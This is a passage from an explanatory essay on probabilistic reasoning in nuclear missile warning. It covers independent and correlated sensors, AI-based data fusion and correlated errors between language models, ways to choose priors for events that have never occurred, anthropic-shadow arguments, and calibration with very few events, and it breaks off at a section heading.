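Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments, since they are less likely to all be flawed than a single argument is. Missile-warning centres apply the same idea to sensors. The United States requires confirmation from independent systems that use different physical principles, a practice known as "dual phenomenology" (Wright and Fetter, 2026, *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*). The US keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming warheads land, but current doctrine allows this only if both infrared satellites and ground radars have detected the attack.

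Checking one sensor against another works better when the two rely on different physics, because a condition that causes a false reading in one often has no effect on the other. Sunlit clouds don't look like missiles on radar, and the rising moon, which caused a false alarm at the Greenland radar in 1960, doesn't look like a rocket engine in infrared satellite data.

Suppose the basic example describes a satellite, and we add a radar with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent and both sound the alarm, each multiplies the odds by 990:

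posterior odds = 990 × 990 to 99,999, or about 10 to 1

The probability of an attack is then about 91 percent. A single sensor would reach that figure only if it gave a false alarm about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. However, the pair detects only 98 percent of attacks, compared with 99 percent for a single sensor, because both sensors have to work.

All of this assumes that the sensors err independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault or condition makes several sensors err together. They might send their data through the same computer or depend on the same software update. The table shows what happens if some causes of the satellite's false alarms also set off the radar.

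| After a satellite alarm, the radar | Likelihood ratio of the radar's response | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds the alarm, errors independent | 990 | 91% |
| Sounds the alarm, 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms also trips it | 99 | 49% |
| Sounds the alarm, 1 in 10 also trips it | 9.9 | 9% |
| Sounds the alarm, every one also trips it | 0.99 | 1% |
| Stays silent when it should have seen something | 0.01 | 0.01% |

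We can't easily tell from experience with the pair which row applies. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, the satellite would produce about 11 in thirty years. If none of them had also tripped the radar, we could be 95 percent confident only that no more than about 24 percent of such alarms are shared. If 24 percent are shared, the probability of an attack after both alarms is only about 4 percent. Justifying the 91 percent figure requires knowing how the equipment works and what the two sensors have in common.

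Astronomers have better data for a similar problem. The network described in *SNEWS* watches for supernovae, or exploding stars, by comparing alarms from several experiments, and aims for at most one false alert per century. If each experiment raises a false alarm once a week and the network requires two alarms within ten seconds, chance coincidences stay within the limit as long as fewer than four experiments are running. The calculation assumes that alarm rates are constant and uncorrelated, and a later paper, also titled *SNEWS*, notes that real rates change. But because each experiment raises an alarm every week, astronomers can soon see whether coincidences happen more often than expected by chance. Missile-warning engineers could try the same check with signals too weak to cause an alarm, although strong false signals may have different causes from weak ones.

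Agreement between the sensors rules out many sensor errors but not misinterpretation, because a research rocket or a test missile produces both heat and radar echoes.

US Strategic Command's 2011 rules for missile warning state that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", according to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The rules also describe a short-range missile warning system that relies mainly on satellites and is designed to allow more false reports because there is so little time to react. Its predecessor produced false alarms in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes 60 alarms about Iraqi Scud missiles, none of which corresponded to an actual attack, and attributes most of them to misread infrared detections. Many people put on protective gear or took shelter, even though the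 military cancelled many of the alerts within minutes.

### Five launches from one satellite

In September 1983, one satellite in the Soviet system reported five launches, and sunlight on clouds probably caused all five reports. Arms Control Wonk (2008) suggests that a storm front moving across the edge of the Earth could bring one thundercloud after another into the light. If we treated the reports as independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 990, we would wrongly put the odds of an attack at billions to one.

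Suppose a real attack would always produce more reports after the first, while a reflection would do so half the time. The four extra reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the probability of an attack from about 1 percent to about 2 percent.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that a long run of unanimous evidence can make a conclusion less likely once we allow for a systemic failure. Suppose ten sensors each detect 90 percent of attacks, independently of one another, and a software fault sets off all ten on 1 day in 10,000. A real attack would trigger all ten only about 35 percent of the time. With the usual prior, the probability of an attack when all ten sound is therefore only about 3 percent. If exactly nine sounded, an attack would be almost certain, because the fault always sets off all ten, and nine separate false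 alarms on the same day are practically impossible. A real fault might not always set off every sensor, but perfect agreement among imperfect sensors is still a reason to check what they have in common.

Warning centres also have to avoid counting the same observation twice. Hayes explains that the US system sends each sensor message over several communication routes in case one fails, and then has to delete the copies. The rules also cover an error called a double release, in which operators report a single missile under two track numbers. Two satellites with overlapping views help distinguish a rocket from a reflection, because they look from different angles and a reflection is unlikely to reach both. But two infrared satellites may share a design, software and a ground station, so they are less independent than a satellite and a radar.

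### How long to wait before silence counts

In the last row of the earlier table, the radar's silence almost cancels the satellite's alarm and brings the probability of an attack down to 1 in 10,000, because the radar would stay silent during a real attack only 1 percent of the time. This calculation applies only once any missiles would be within the radar's view. Before then, the radar would be silent whether or not there was an attack, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

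Wright and Fetter give a timeline for an intercontinental missile fired at the United States. Satellites detect the engine after about 1 minute, and ground radars detect the warheads after about 10. Warning teams must report their initial confidence as "no", "medium" or "high" after about 4 minutes, and if it is medium or high, officers notify the president between the fourth and ninth minutes. The initial report therefore comes before the radars can confirm or contradict it, so an officer would be wrong to lower the confidence level at that point because the radars had detected nothing. If Soviet radars needed a similar time, the lack of radar detections was little help to Petrov in the first minutes.

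Waiting for the radars takes up about a third of the missile's 30-minute flight. For a weapon in low orbit, it might take up three-quarters, because radars might detect the weapon only 15 minutes into a 20-minute flight. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models the same dilemma for an intelligence analyst, who must decide whether to warn of an attack now or wait for more evidence. The best choice depends partly on whether the signals are independent and how long a response takes.

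Gaps in coverage also make a sensor's silence weaker evidence against an attack. According to Hayes, the US rules rate a type of sensor "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat could come. If the radars cover exactly 75 percent, and an attack is equally likely to come from any part of the area, they would miss about 26 percent of attacks. Their silence would then lower the probability of an attack after a satellite alarm from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent, rather than to 0.01 percent. An operator who knew only that the radars were "green" could easily overestimate how strongly their silence counts against an attack.

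### Merging the sources with AI

There are now efforts to automate much of this checking. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose AI software by 24 September 2026. The software would combine satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture and produce "confidence-scored alerts". New data should affect the display within five seconds, preferably two. Alerts could go to human analysts or directly into automated systems. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that defence contractors, including Northrop Grumman (with Camgian) and BAE (with Scale AI), have also begun to work with AI companies on missile defence.

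There is a reasonable case for merging data from different sensors. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese missile warning, write that merging makes noise or errors in any one sensor matter less, lets the system keep working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection. Software could also combine two signals that are each too weak to cause an alarm. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

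AI might also recognise faulty equipment. Agahi describes systems that search sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a malfunction. In the earlier example, software that caught nine in ten of the unlisted causes would reduce their daily chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and raise the probability that an alarm was real from 0.09 percent to 0.5 percent. But software most easily learns to recognise faults that have happened before, and the most dangerous new ones may not look like malfunctions. The test software of November 1979, for example, produced data that resembled an attack.

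In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, supports using AI to merge early-warning data. He points out that US warning systems already rely heavily on automation to process infrared and radar data. He considers the added risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the existing risk, but gives no figures for either. Other participants at the meeting for which he wrote worried that merging the data this way could make accidental errors more likely.

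Long also suggests adding intelligence about an adversary's nuclear readiness. This is relevant, but officers may already have used it to estimate beforehand how likely an attack was. If a report should raise the odds of an attack tenfold, and both the software and the officer include it, the odds rise a hundredfold.

A combined score can also hide that two reports have the same origin. Suppose the software receives a satellite alarm and then an intelligence report, based on that alarm, that a launch has occurred. If the software treats the report as independent and gives it the same weight as a radar alarm, it will show a 91 percent probability of attack, when the correct figure is still about 1 percent. People can make this mistake too, but if they see the report separately, they can ask where it came from.

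Richter and Tom argue that merging data can undermine the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree. Under time pressure, officers might trust a confident combined verdict instead of asking whether each sensor had detected the missile on its own. China has both infrared satellites and large radars, but Chinese military researchers have concentrated on combining data from the two into a single verdict. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, though they rely on published research and admit that it is hard to be sure. They would see it as a sign of such a rule if China assessed each type of sensor separately or treated the combined result as only advisory.

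Having several AI models examine the same data adds less protection than the number of models suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If their errors are about equally large, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.5. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, so better models may not solve the problem. These tests involved text, and programs trained on different sensor data could be more independent. But if several models read the same satellite feed, its faults will affect them all.

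AI can also influence a warning without the people who receive it knowing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that errors could spread from ordinary military and intelligence systems into the information leaders use for nuclear decisions, and give them false confidence. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for regular independent reviews in every nuclear-armed country, because AI may invalidate assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the assumption that systems behave largely as designed.

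Faster software can't replace the second sensor either. Even if it updates its display within five seconds, it has no radar data for the first ten minutes of an intercontinental missile's flight. A higher combined score during those ten minutes has to come from the satellites or other intelligence, so it isn't radar confirmation.

DIU requires the software to show its reasoning and the origin of its data, which could let operators trace a score back to individual sensors. How well this works will depend on details the announcement leaves to the companies. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such systems together with the people who will use them, for both false alarms and deliberate manipulation. A useful test would feed the same simulated fault into the satellite and radar channels. If the score rises almost as much as it does for two independent detections, the software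 is counting one fault as two pieces of evidence.

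## Where a prior probability can come from when the event has never happened

A second sensor can multiply the odds of an attack by nearly a thousand, but the result also depends on the prior odds. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so the prior has to come from a statistical rule, related events, theory or someone's judgement. These sources can give priors that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

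### The reference class problem

A base rate depends on which class of cases we count, and every event belongs to many classes. The night of 26 September 1983 was one of about 14,000 nights since the first use of nuclear weapons. It was also a night in a tense autumn, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and a night when a new warning system gave an alarm. None of these classes contains a nuclear missile attack. If we widen the class to surprise attacks by one major power on another, it includes cases such as the German invasion of the Soviet Union and the attack on Pearl Harbor, both in 1941, but neither attacker had to fear nuclear retaliation.

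Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrow classes resemble the case at hand but contain few events or none, while broad ones contain events that may not be relevant. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief. An officer who states a degree of belief instead of a frequency still has to decide which features of the night matter. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about doctors who estimate a single patient's chances.

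### Rules for a count of zero

The obvious estimate for an event that has happened zero times in 80 years is zero, which no alarm could ever raise. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this:

probability of the event in the next trial = (events + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

We assume at the start that every yearly probability p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n years without the event, the plausibility of each p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p is 1 ÷ (n + 2). This average is the chance of the event in the next year, so after 80 event-free years the chance is 1 in 82. This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one of them with the event, and taking the fraction of years in which it happened.

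Other starting assumptions amount to adding different imaginary data. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each one to the basic example, in which an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack on a given day by 990.

| Starting assumption | Imaginary data | Chance of attack next year | Probability of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | One attack in two years | 1 in 82 | 3.2% |
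| Jeffreys | Half an attack in one year | 1 in 162 | 1.6% |
| Haldane | None | 0 | 0% |

Statisticians call all three priors "noninformative" because they are meant to add almost nothing to the data. They give nearly the same answer when there is plenty of data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that they don't when the count is zero, so nobody can defend one of them as simply objective. The first two are also implausible as beliefs, because both put the chance of an attack in the first year at 50 percent. After 80 years without either event, each would give the same probability for an invasion from space as for a nuclear attack. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts how John Venn, John Maynard Keynes and others ridiculed Laplace's rule.

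The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes in ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1 in 3, but if each year is a trial, it is 10 in 21. They recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After a time T without the event, the probability that it occurs within a further time t is t ÷ (T + t), which is one half in this example.

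For a single day after 80 quiet years, the formula gives a prior of about 1 in 29,000, so an alarm means a 3.3 percent chance of attack, almost the same as with Laplace's rule. The choice of record matters far more than the choice of formula. If the Soviet crew in 1983 had used only the nine months since their satellite system entered service, the prior would have been about 1 in 275, and an alarm with the example's error rates would have meant a 78 percent chance of attack. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula gives poor guidance in cases like this, where the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

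We could also skip Bayes' rule and treat each alarm as a trial. NORAD held seven threat assessment conferences between January 1978 and June 1980, and none concerned a real attack. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 9 chance that the next one is real. The earlier calculation from daily rates used the same rule with a different reference class and gave about 1 in 740.

A detector's false-alarm rate can be a zero count too. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000, and the test detected 99.9 percent of cases. What the result meant depended on the estimated rate of false positives:

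| Estimate of the false-positive rate | Value | Probability that Casey had the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 100% |
| Average, after consulting medical experts | 1 in 14,000 | 5.3% |
| Upper 95 percent limit | 3 in 13,000 | 1.8% |

People often choose an upper limit to be cautious, but using one for a test's false-positive rate understates the probability that someone who tests positive has the disorder. Likewise, an engineer who deliberately overstates a missile detector's false-alarm rate understates the chance of an attack when the alarm sounds. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information and, for a single case, the average of the resulting distribution.

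Analysts can put that information into the prior as deliberately chosen imaginary data. Suppose they think, before looking at the record, that attacks should occur about once in 274 years, as in the basic example. The effect of the record depends on how firmly they hold this belief. If they treat it as equivalent to having seen one attack in 274 years, 80 years without an attack lower the estimated rate to one in 354 years. If they hold it less firmly and treat it as equivalent to a tenth of an attack in 27 years, the same 80 years lower the rate to one in about 1,070 years. The probability that an alarm signals a real attack is then about 0.8 percent in the first case and 0.25 percent in the second.

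In *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls propose estimating the prior for railway accidents from data on a group of related events. The method suits industries in which many kinds of accident are rare but some have happened. For nuclear war, the closest equivalent to such data is the record of events that could have led to one.

### Estimating the steps that lead to it

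A fault tree breaks an event into the steps that would have to occur for it to happen. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used one to estimate how often the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. In its simplest branch:

1. A false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference. US data for 1977 to 1983 showed two such conferences in some years and none in others.
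2. Officers escalate it to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.
3. The president or the Russian leader decides to launch before the incoming missiles would arrive.

The yearly rate for this branch is the rate of the first step multiplied by the probabilities of the other two. Another branch applies during a crisis, when a single unresolved display conference might be enough to bring in the leaders. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly probability of a crisis between 0 and 6 percent, most likely 2 percent, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They then added up the branches 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges each time.

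| | Launch possible in calm periods | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly probability | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90 percent of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

These figures come from the preprint, which differs from the published article. They concern launches made by mistake, but a mistaken launch by one country counts as a real attack for the other country's warning system. If each side accounts for half of the mean, each faces about one mistaken attack in 100 years. An alarm in the basic example would then mean a 2.6 percent chance of attack. Across the middle 90 percent of results, that chance ranges from 0.03 to 9 percent. Including deliberate attacks would raise it.

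The fault tree only partly replaces the zero-count rules. No American false alarm had reached a missile attack conference, and no leader had launched in response to one, so the model uses the same uniform starting assumption as Laplace's rule for these steps. Barrett and colleagues point out that with fewer false alarms, there is less evidence that officers rarely escalate them, so the estimated chance of escalation rises, which cancels part of the benefit.

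The data for the first step are also limited, because they cover only seven years. The model treats Soviet and Russian procedures as equivalent to American ones, assumes that false-alarm rates haven't changed much since 1983, and leaves out causes that its designers didn't think of. Checking the total against history helps little, because by the 95 percent standard, 37 years without such a war rule out only yearly probabilities above about 8 percent.

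Even so, the tree shows which assumptions matter. The time leaders have to decide was among the most important, while the rate of nuclear terrorism, though very uncertain, made little difference. An analyst who disagrees with one step can change it and recalculate, which isn't possible with the 1 in 82 estimate.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

If a catastrophe is a larger version of something common, the smaller events may show how quickly frequency falls with size. Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate floods higher than any on record. They choose a high threshold and study how far past events exceeded it. For many kinds of data, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that an event above it exceeds it by at least y is approximately:

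(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the probability falls as the excess grows. A negative ξ sets a maximum possible size, and a positive ξ makes very large events much more likely. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a river rises above 5 metres once a year on average, and σ is half a metre. How often will it reach 10 metres?

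| Shape ξ | How often the river reaches 10 metres |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Never |
| 0 | Once in about 22,000 years |
| 0.2 | Once in about 240 years |

Fifty years of data would leave a standard error of about 0.14 in the shape parameter ξ, too large to reliably distinguish the three cases. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 400 years of data, and the climate and the riverbed would probably change in that time. The theory gives the general form of the tail, but ξ has to be estimated from data that include very few extreme events.

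Extrapolation fails altogether when large events have a different cause from small ones. Russian warning crews see about 90 launches a year, nearly all of them tests or space missions. A curve fitted to the number of missiles launched per day and extended to 200 would describe how armed forces schedule tests. An attack with 200 missiles would follow from a political decision, and test launches don't make that decision more or less likely. Wars are a better basis for extrapolation, since their death tolls range from hundreds to tens of millions. But nuclear weapons may have made large wars rarer while making the largest possible war much worse, so wars before 1945 may not belong on the same curve as later ones.

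### Physical models

Scientists can sometimes count the causes of an event instead of the event. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) contrasts the craters that past asteroids left on Earth with the asteroids now in orbit. Craters erode and are hard to date, while telescopes can find the objects that might hit us next. A known orbit can also give an impact probability for a particular asteroid.

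*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses a physical model and the ages of planets to estimate the frequency of disasters that would destroy the Earth outright, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space into a more stable state. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them. Because the Earth formed relatively late, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

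A model like this depends on its theory being correct and complete, so the earlier example of a flawed one-in-a-billion estimate applies here too. Physics is also less useful when people cause the event. It can rule out some attacks by showing which countries have missiles within range and how many they could launch at once, but it can't give the probability that a government will order an attack.

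### Asking experts

Experts can use information that no record or model contains, such as how a government is likely to react to a threat. But their estimates of catastrophic risks vary widely. The US senator Richard Lugar surveyed national security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The answers, as Barrett and colleagues used them, ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and the most common answer, about 5 percent, had only 23 percent of the weight.

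Most respondents were thinking of terrorists, so the survey doesn't provide a prior for a missile attack. But suppose experts gave similar answers about missiles aimed at one country. An expert who said 1 percent in ten years would take an alarm in the basic example to mean a 0.3 percent chance of attack. An expert who said 5 percent would put the chance at 1.4 percent, and one who said 50 percent would put it at 16 percent.

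The form of the question affects the answers. Barrett and colleagues suspect that two known biases made the survey's estimates higher than its respondents believed. People's answers move towards numbers they have just seen, and people tend to spread their answers over the options a form offers. If the options run evenly from 0 to 100 percent, both biases tend to push estimates of a rare event upwards.

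Experts' estimates can be combined in different ways, and for rare events the method of averaging can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose one expert puts the daily chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which depends almost entirely on the first expert's estimate. The geometric average, the square root of the two multiplied together, is about 1 in 32,000. After an alarm, the ordinary average gives a 33 percent chance of attack and the geometric average gives 3 percent.

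### Catastrophes that leave no observers

All estimates from a historical record assume that the record is a fair sample. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the record can't be a fair sample of catastrophes that might have wiped us out, because our past can't include one that did. They call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

"Anthropic Shadow" gives the example of a supervolcano that has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, when humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Humanity then gets through the period without an eruption in 50 percent of cases and survives an eruption in 5 percent. Of the cases in which humanity survives, only 5 in 55, or 1 in 11, include an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see. This factor grows as the event becomes deadlier, and the paper concludes that historical records cannot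 be used to estimate the chance of an event that no one could survive.

Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. Survivors do see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out.

We can check this with eleven periods that had a single eruption among them, which people survived. We compare the theory that the chance of an eruption in any period is 1 in 2 with the theory that it is 1 in 11.

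| Evidence | Favours |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11, by a factor of about 281 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | 1 in 2, by a factor of about 3.9 |
| Both together | 1 in 11, by a factor of about 72 |

The combined factor of 72 is the same as we would get from a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, where nobody's survival depends on the result. Once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance of surviving them depends on how deadly they are, not how often they happen. Ćirković and colleagues considered only the second row.

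Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who studies the Earth's record and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. This observer should clearly treat the record as ordinary evidence. A person on Earth knows the same facts about volcanoes, so Thomas sees no reason for the two to reach different estimates. Thomas expects the step about how someone should reason about chances before knowing which observer they are to remain controversial.

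An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also defends the simple estimate from the record, though it acknowledges that many capable people disagree. According to *Anthropics made easy?*, having survived the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, though that evidence may be weak. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident and declares it safe. The juggler is wrong because a few months without an accident are too little evidence to outweigh the strong reasons to think the hobby dangerous, not because a dead juggler couldn't have reported the result.

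The arithmetic supports these replies, and the dispute matters little for missile warning. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record it. Even by the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues, if observers have at least an even chance of surviving a catastrophe, the record understates its probability by at most a factor of two. That is no more than the difference between the estimates from Laplace's rule and Jeffreys' prior.

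### One number or a range

With so many defensible priors, it is unclear whether anyone should give a single number. Precise Bayesians think that a rational person has one probability for each event. Their main argument is that an officer deciding whether to wake the president acts as if the probability were above or below some level, and that someone whose decisions fit no consistent set of probabilities may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

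A single probability may not show evidence quality, which is how well founded an estimate is, not how high it is. Precise Bayesians reply that evidence quality shows in how much new evidence changes the probability. Someone who has never tossed a particular coin and someone who has tossed it 2,000 times may both put the probability of heads at 50 percent. If the next toss lands heads, Laplace's rule raises the first person's estimate to 67 percent but barely changes the second's.

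Defenders of ranges, or imprecise probabilities, object that the first person had no reason to choose 50 percent, and that no evidence favours 1 in 82 over 1 in 162 for a nuclear attack. They would use a set of probabilities and apply Bayes' rule to each. If the daily prior lies between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, the probability after an alarm in the basic example lies between 0.1 and 9 percent.

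Ranges have problems of their own:

- **The ends are arbitrary too.** It is as hard to justify a lower limit of 1 in 1,000,000 as to justify a single number.
- **They may not settle what to do.** If officers should act at 5 percent, a range from 0.1 to 9 percent gives no answer. Acting on the upper end would mean reacting to almost every alarm, and waiting until the lower end reaches 5 percent could mean ignoring a real attack.
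- **Complete ignorance may never end.** If the set includes every prior between 0 and 1, then some prior in it is low enough to keep the probability near 0 after any amount of evidence, and another is high enough to keep it near 1.
- **Learning more can widen them.** Philosophers call this dilation.

Suppose a technician tosses a fair coin and sends a test signal if it lands heads. A lamp at the other end should light when there is a signal, but someone may have wired it backwards, and nobody knows how likely that is. Before looking at the lamp, an officer puts the chance of a signal at exactly 50 percent. If the lamp is lit, there is a signal only if the wiring is correct, so the chance is now anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The same happens if the lamp is dark. The officer therefore knows in advance that looking will replace a precise probability with a useless range.

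Defenders of ranges reply that this is the right response to an instrument nobody understands. A Bayesian who uses precise probabilities would have to assign one to the wiring, perhaps 50 percent, and would then learn nothing from the lamp. Neither result helps the officer, who needs someone to check the wiring.

The probability range in the missile example widens in a less troubling way. It is about 0.01 percentage points wide before the alarm and about 9 points wide afterwards, but the upper odds are about a hundred times the lower odds in both cases. The alarm makes an existing disagreement about the prior important without making anyone more ignorant.

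A range of probabilities is most useful to a warning system when both ends lead to the same decision. If officers would act only above 20 percent, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 0.1 percent or 9 percent. When the threshold falls inside the range, someone has to choose a prior or a rule for acting without one, and the software's designers have no special authority to make that choice.

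### Leaving the prior to the people responsible

The alert could instead report only the likelihood ratio, which is 990 in the basic example, and leave the prior to the officials responsible for the decision. Engineers can test part of this ratio against records of quiet days. The officials may know about troop movements or negotiations that the software doesn't. Keeping the prior separate also makes it easier to avoid counting the same intelligence report in both the prior and the alert.

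But the officials then need a prior before the alarm sounds, because afterwards the alarm will influence what they think they believed. They also have to revise it as relations with the other country change. The table shows what an alarm means if the prior rises tenfold in a crisis.

| Source of the prior | Normal times | Crisis, prior ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example, one attack in 274 years | 1.0% | 9% |
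| Jeffreys' prior after 80 years | 1.6% | 14% |
| Fault tree, half of the mean | 2.6% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule after 80 years | 3.2% | 25% |

The rise could be much larger. In Barrett and colleagues' mean estimates, about half of the yearly risk comes from crises, which under their assumptions take up little more than half a day in an average year. A day of crisis would then be several hundred times as dangerous as a normal day. If the prior in the basic example rose 600-fold, the chance of attack given the alarm would be 86 percent. The same estimates imply that roughly one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. This rate seems high, and the uniform starting assumption about leaders' decisions probably explains much of it.

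NORAD once used a cruder method to include the prior. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, it in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence. Under this rule, confidence would have been high both when two independent sensors indicated an attack and when one sensor did so during a crisis that raised the prior tenfold. In the basic example, however, the chance of attack is 91 percent in the first case and only 9 percent in the second.

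The likelihood ratio can also change in a crisis. Forces on both sides move and test more equipment, which creates more harmless events for sensors to detect. Blair reports that NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack, and was prepared to treat an unexplained outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. An ordinary breakdown could then count as evidence of war. Officials who choose their own prior therefore need to know whether the engineers measured the likelihood ratio in conditions like the present ones. If the false-alarm rate in a crisis is ten times as high as usual, it cancels a tenfold rise in the prior, and the probability of an attack given an alarm is again about 1 percent.

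## What calibration can mean when there are no events to count

Officials who combine an alarm with their own prior still need to know whether they can trust the alarm's figures. For common events, they can compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. Researchers often summarise this comparison as a calibration error. To calculate it, they group forecasts of similar probability, measure the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

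### Always saying zero

If a record contains no events, a system that forecasts a probability of zero every day has a calibration error of zero. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events in that set. Taken strictly, this definition makes zero the only calibrated forecast for a record with no events.

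An officer who put the chance of a nuclear missile attack at 1 in 100,000 every day for 80 years would have predicted 0.29 attacks in total. One who said 1 in 10,000 would have predicted 2.9, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 5 percent if that forecast was right. The record of no attacks is therefore evidence against daily forecasts much above 1 in 10,000, but it is hardly any help in choosing between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion.

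Calibration error can mislead even when there are a few events to count. *EVEREST* (Žilinskas, Shorten and Mareček, 2026) describes a model that forecasts solar flares from measurements of the Sun's magnetic field. In its hardest task, the model forecast whether a sunspot region would produce a strong flare, of class M5 or above, within 72 hours. The test data contained 71,729 short stretches of measurements, called windows, and a strong flare followed only 104 of them. The model gave a warning for about 97 percent of those 104 windows, and its calibration error was low, at 0.016. A model that always gave a probability of zero would have had an even lower error, 0.0014, and missed every flare.

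### Eight correct warnings out of eight

EVEREST gave only eight windows a probability above 80 percent, and a strong flare followed each one. The eight forecasts were between 80 and 83 percent, so the result fits good calibration. If the true success rate were 80 percent, eight out of eight would happen 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Žilinskas and colleagues conclude that the model is "highly trustworthy" at this level, but by the 95 percent standard used earlier, the result also fits a true success rate as low as 69 percent.

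Even this assumes that the eight windows are separate trials. The data have a reading every 12 minutes, so one flare could count as the outcome for up to 360 windows in the 72 hours before it. If all eight came from one sunspot region before one flare, they are closer to one success than to eight.

The number of correct alarms needed rises quickly with the confidence we want to justify.

| To rule out a true success rate of | Correct alarms needed in a row |
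|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

It takes at least 29 alarms, all correct, to distinguish a system that is right 99 percent of the time from one that is right 90 percent of the time. If one alarm is false, it takes at least 46. A system that is right 99 percent of the time has a 25 percent chance of at least one false alarm in its first 29. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so there are no correct alarms to count.

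Near certainty is much easier to refute than to confirm. If the 99.9 percent reported from the Greenland radar in October 1960 meant the probability of an attack, a correct figure would have left only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarm was false. The alarm was false, which is strong evidence that the figure was wrong. It would have been very weak evidence against a stated probability of 1 percent.

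### The rule of three

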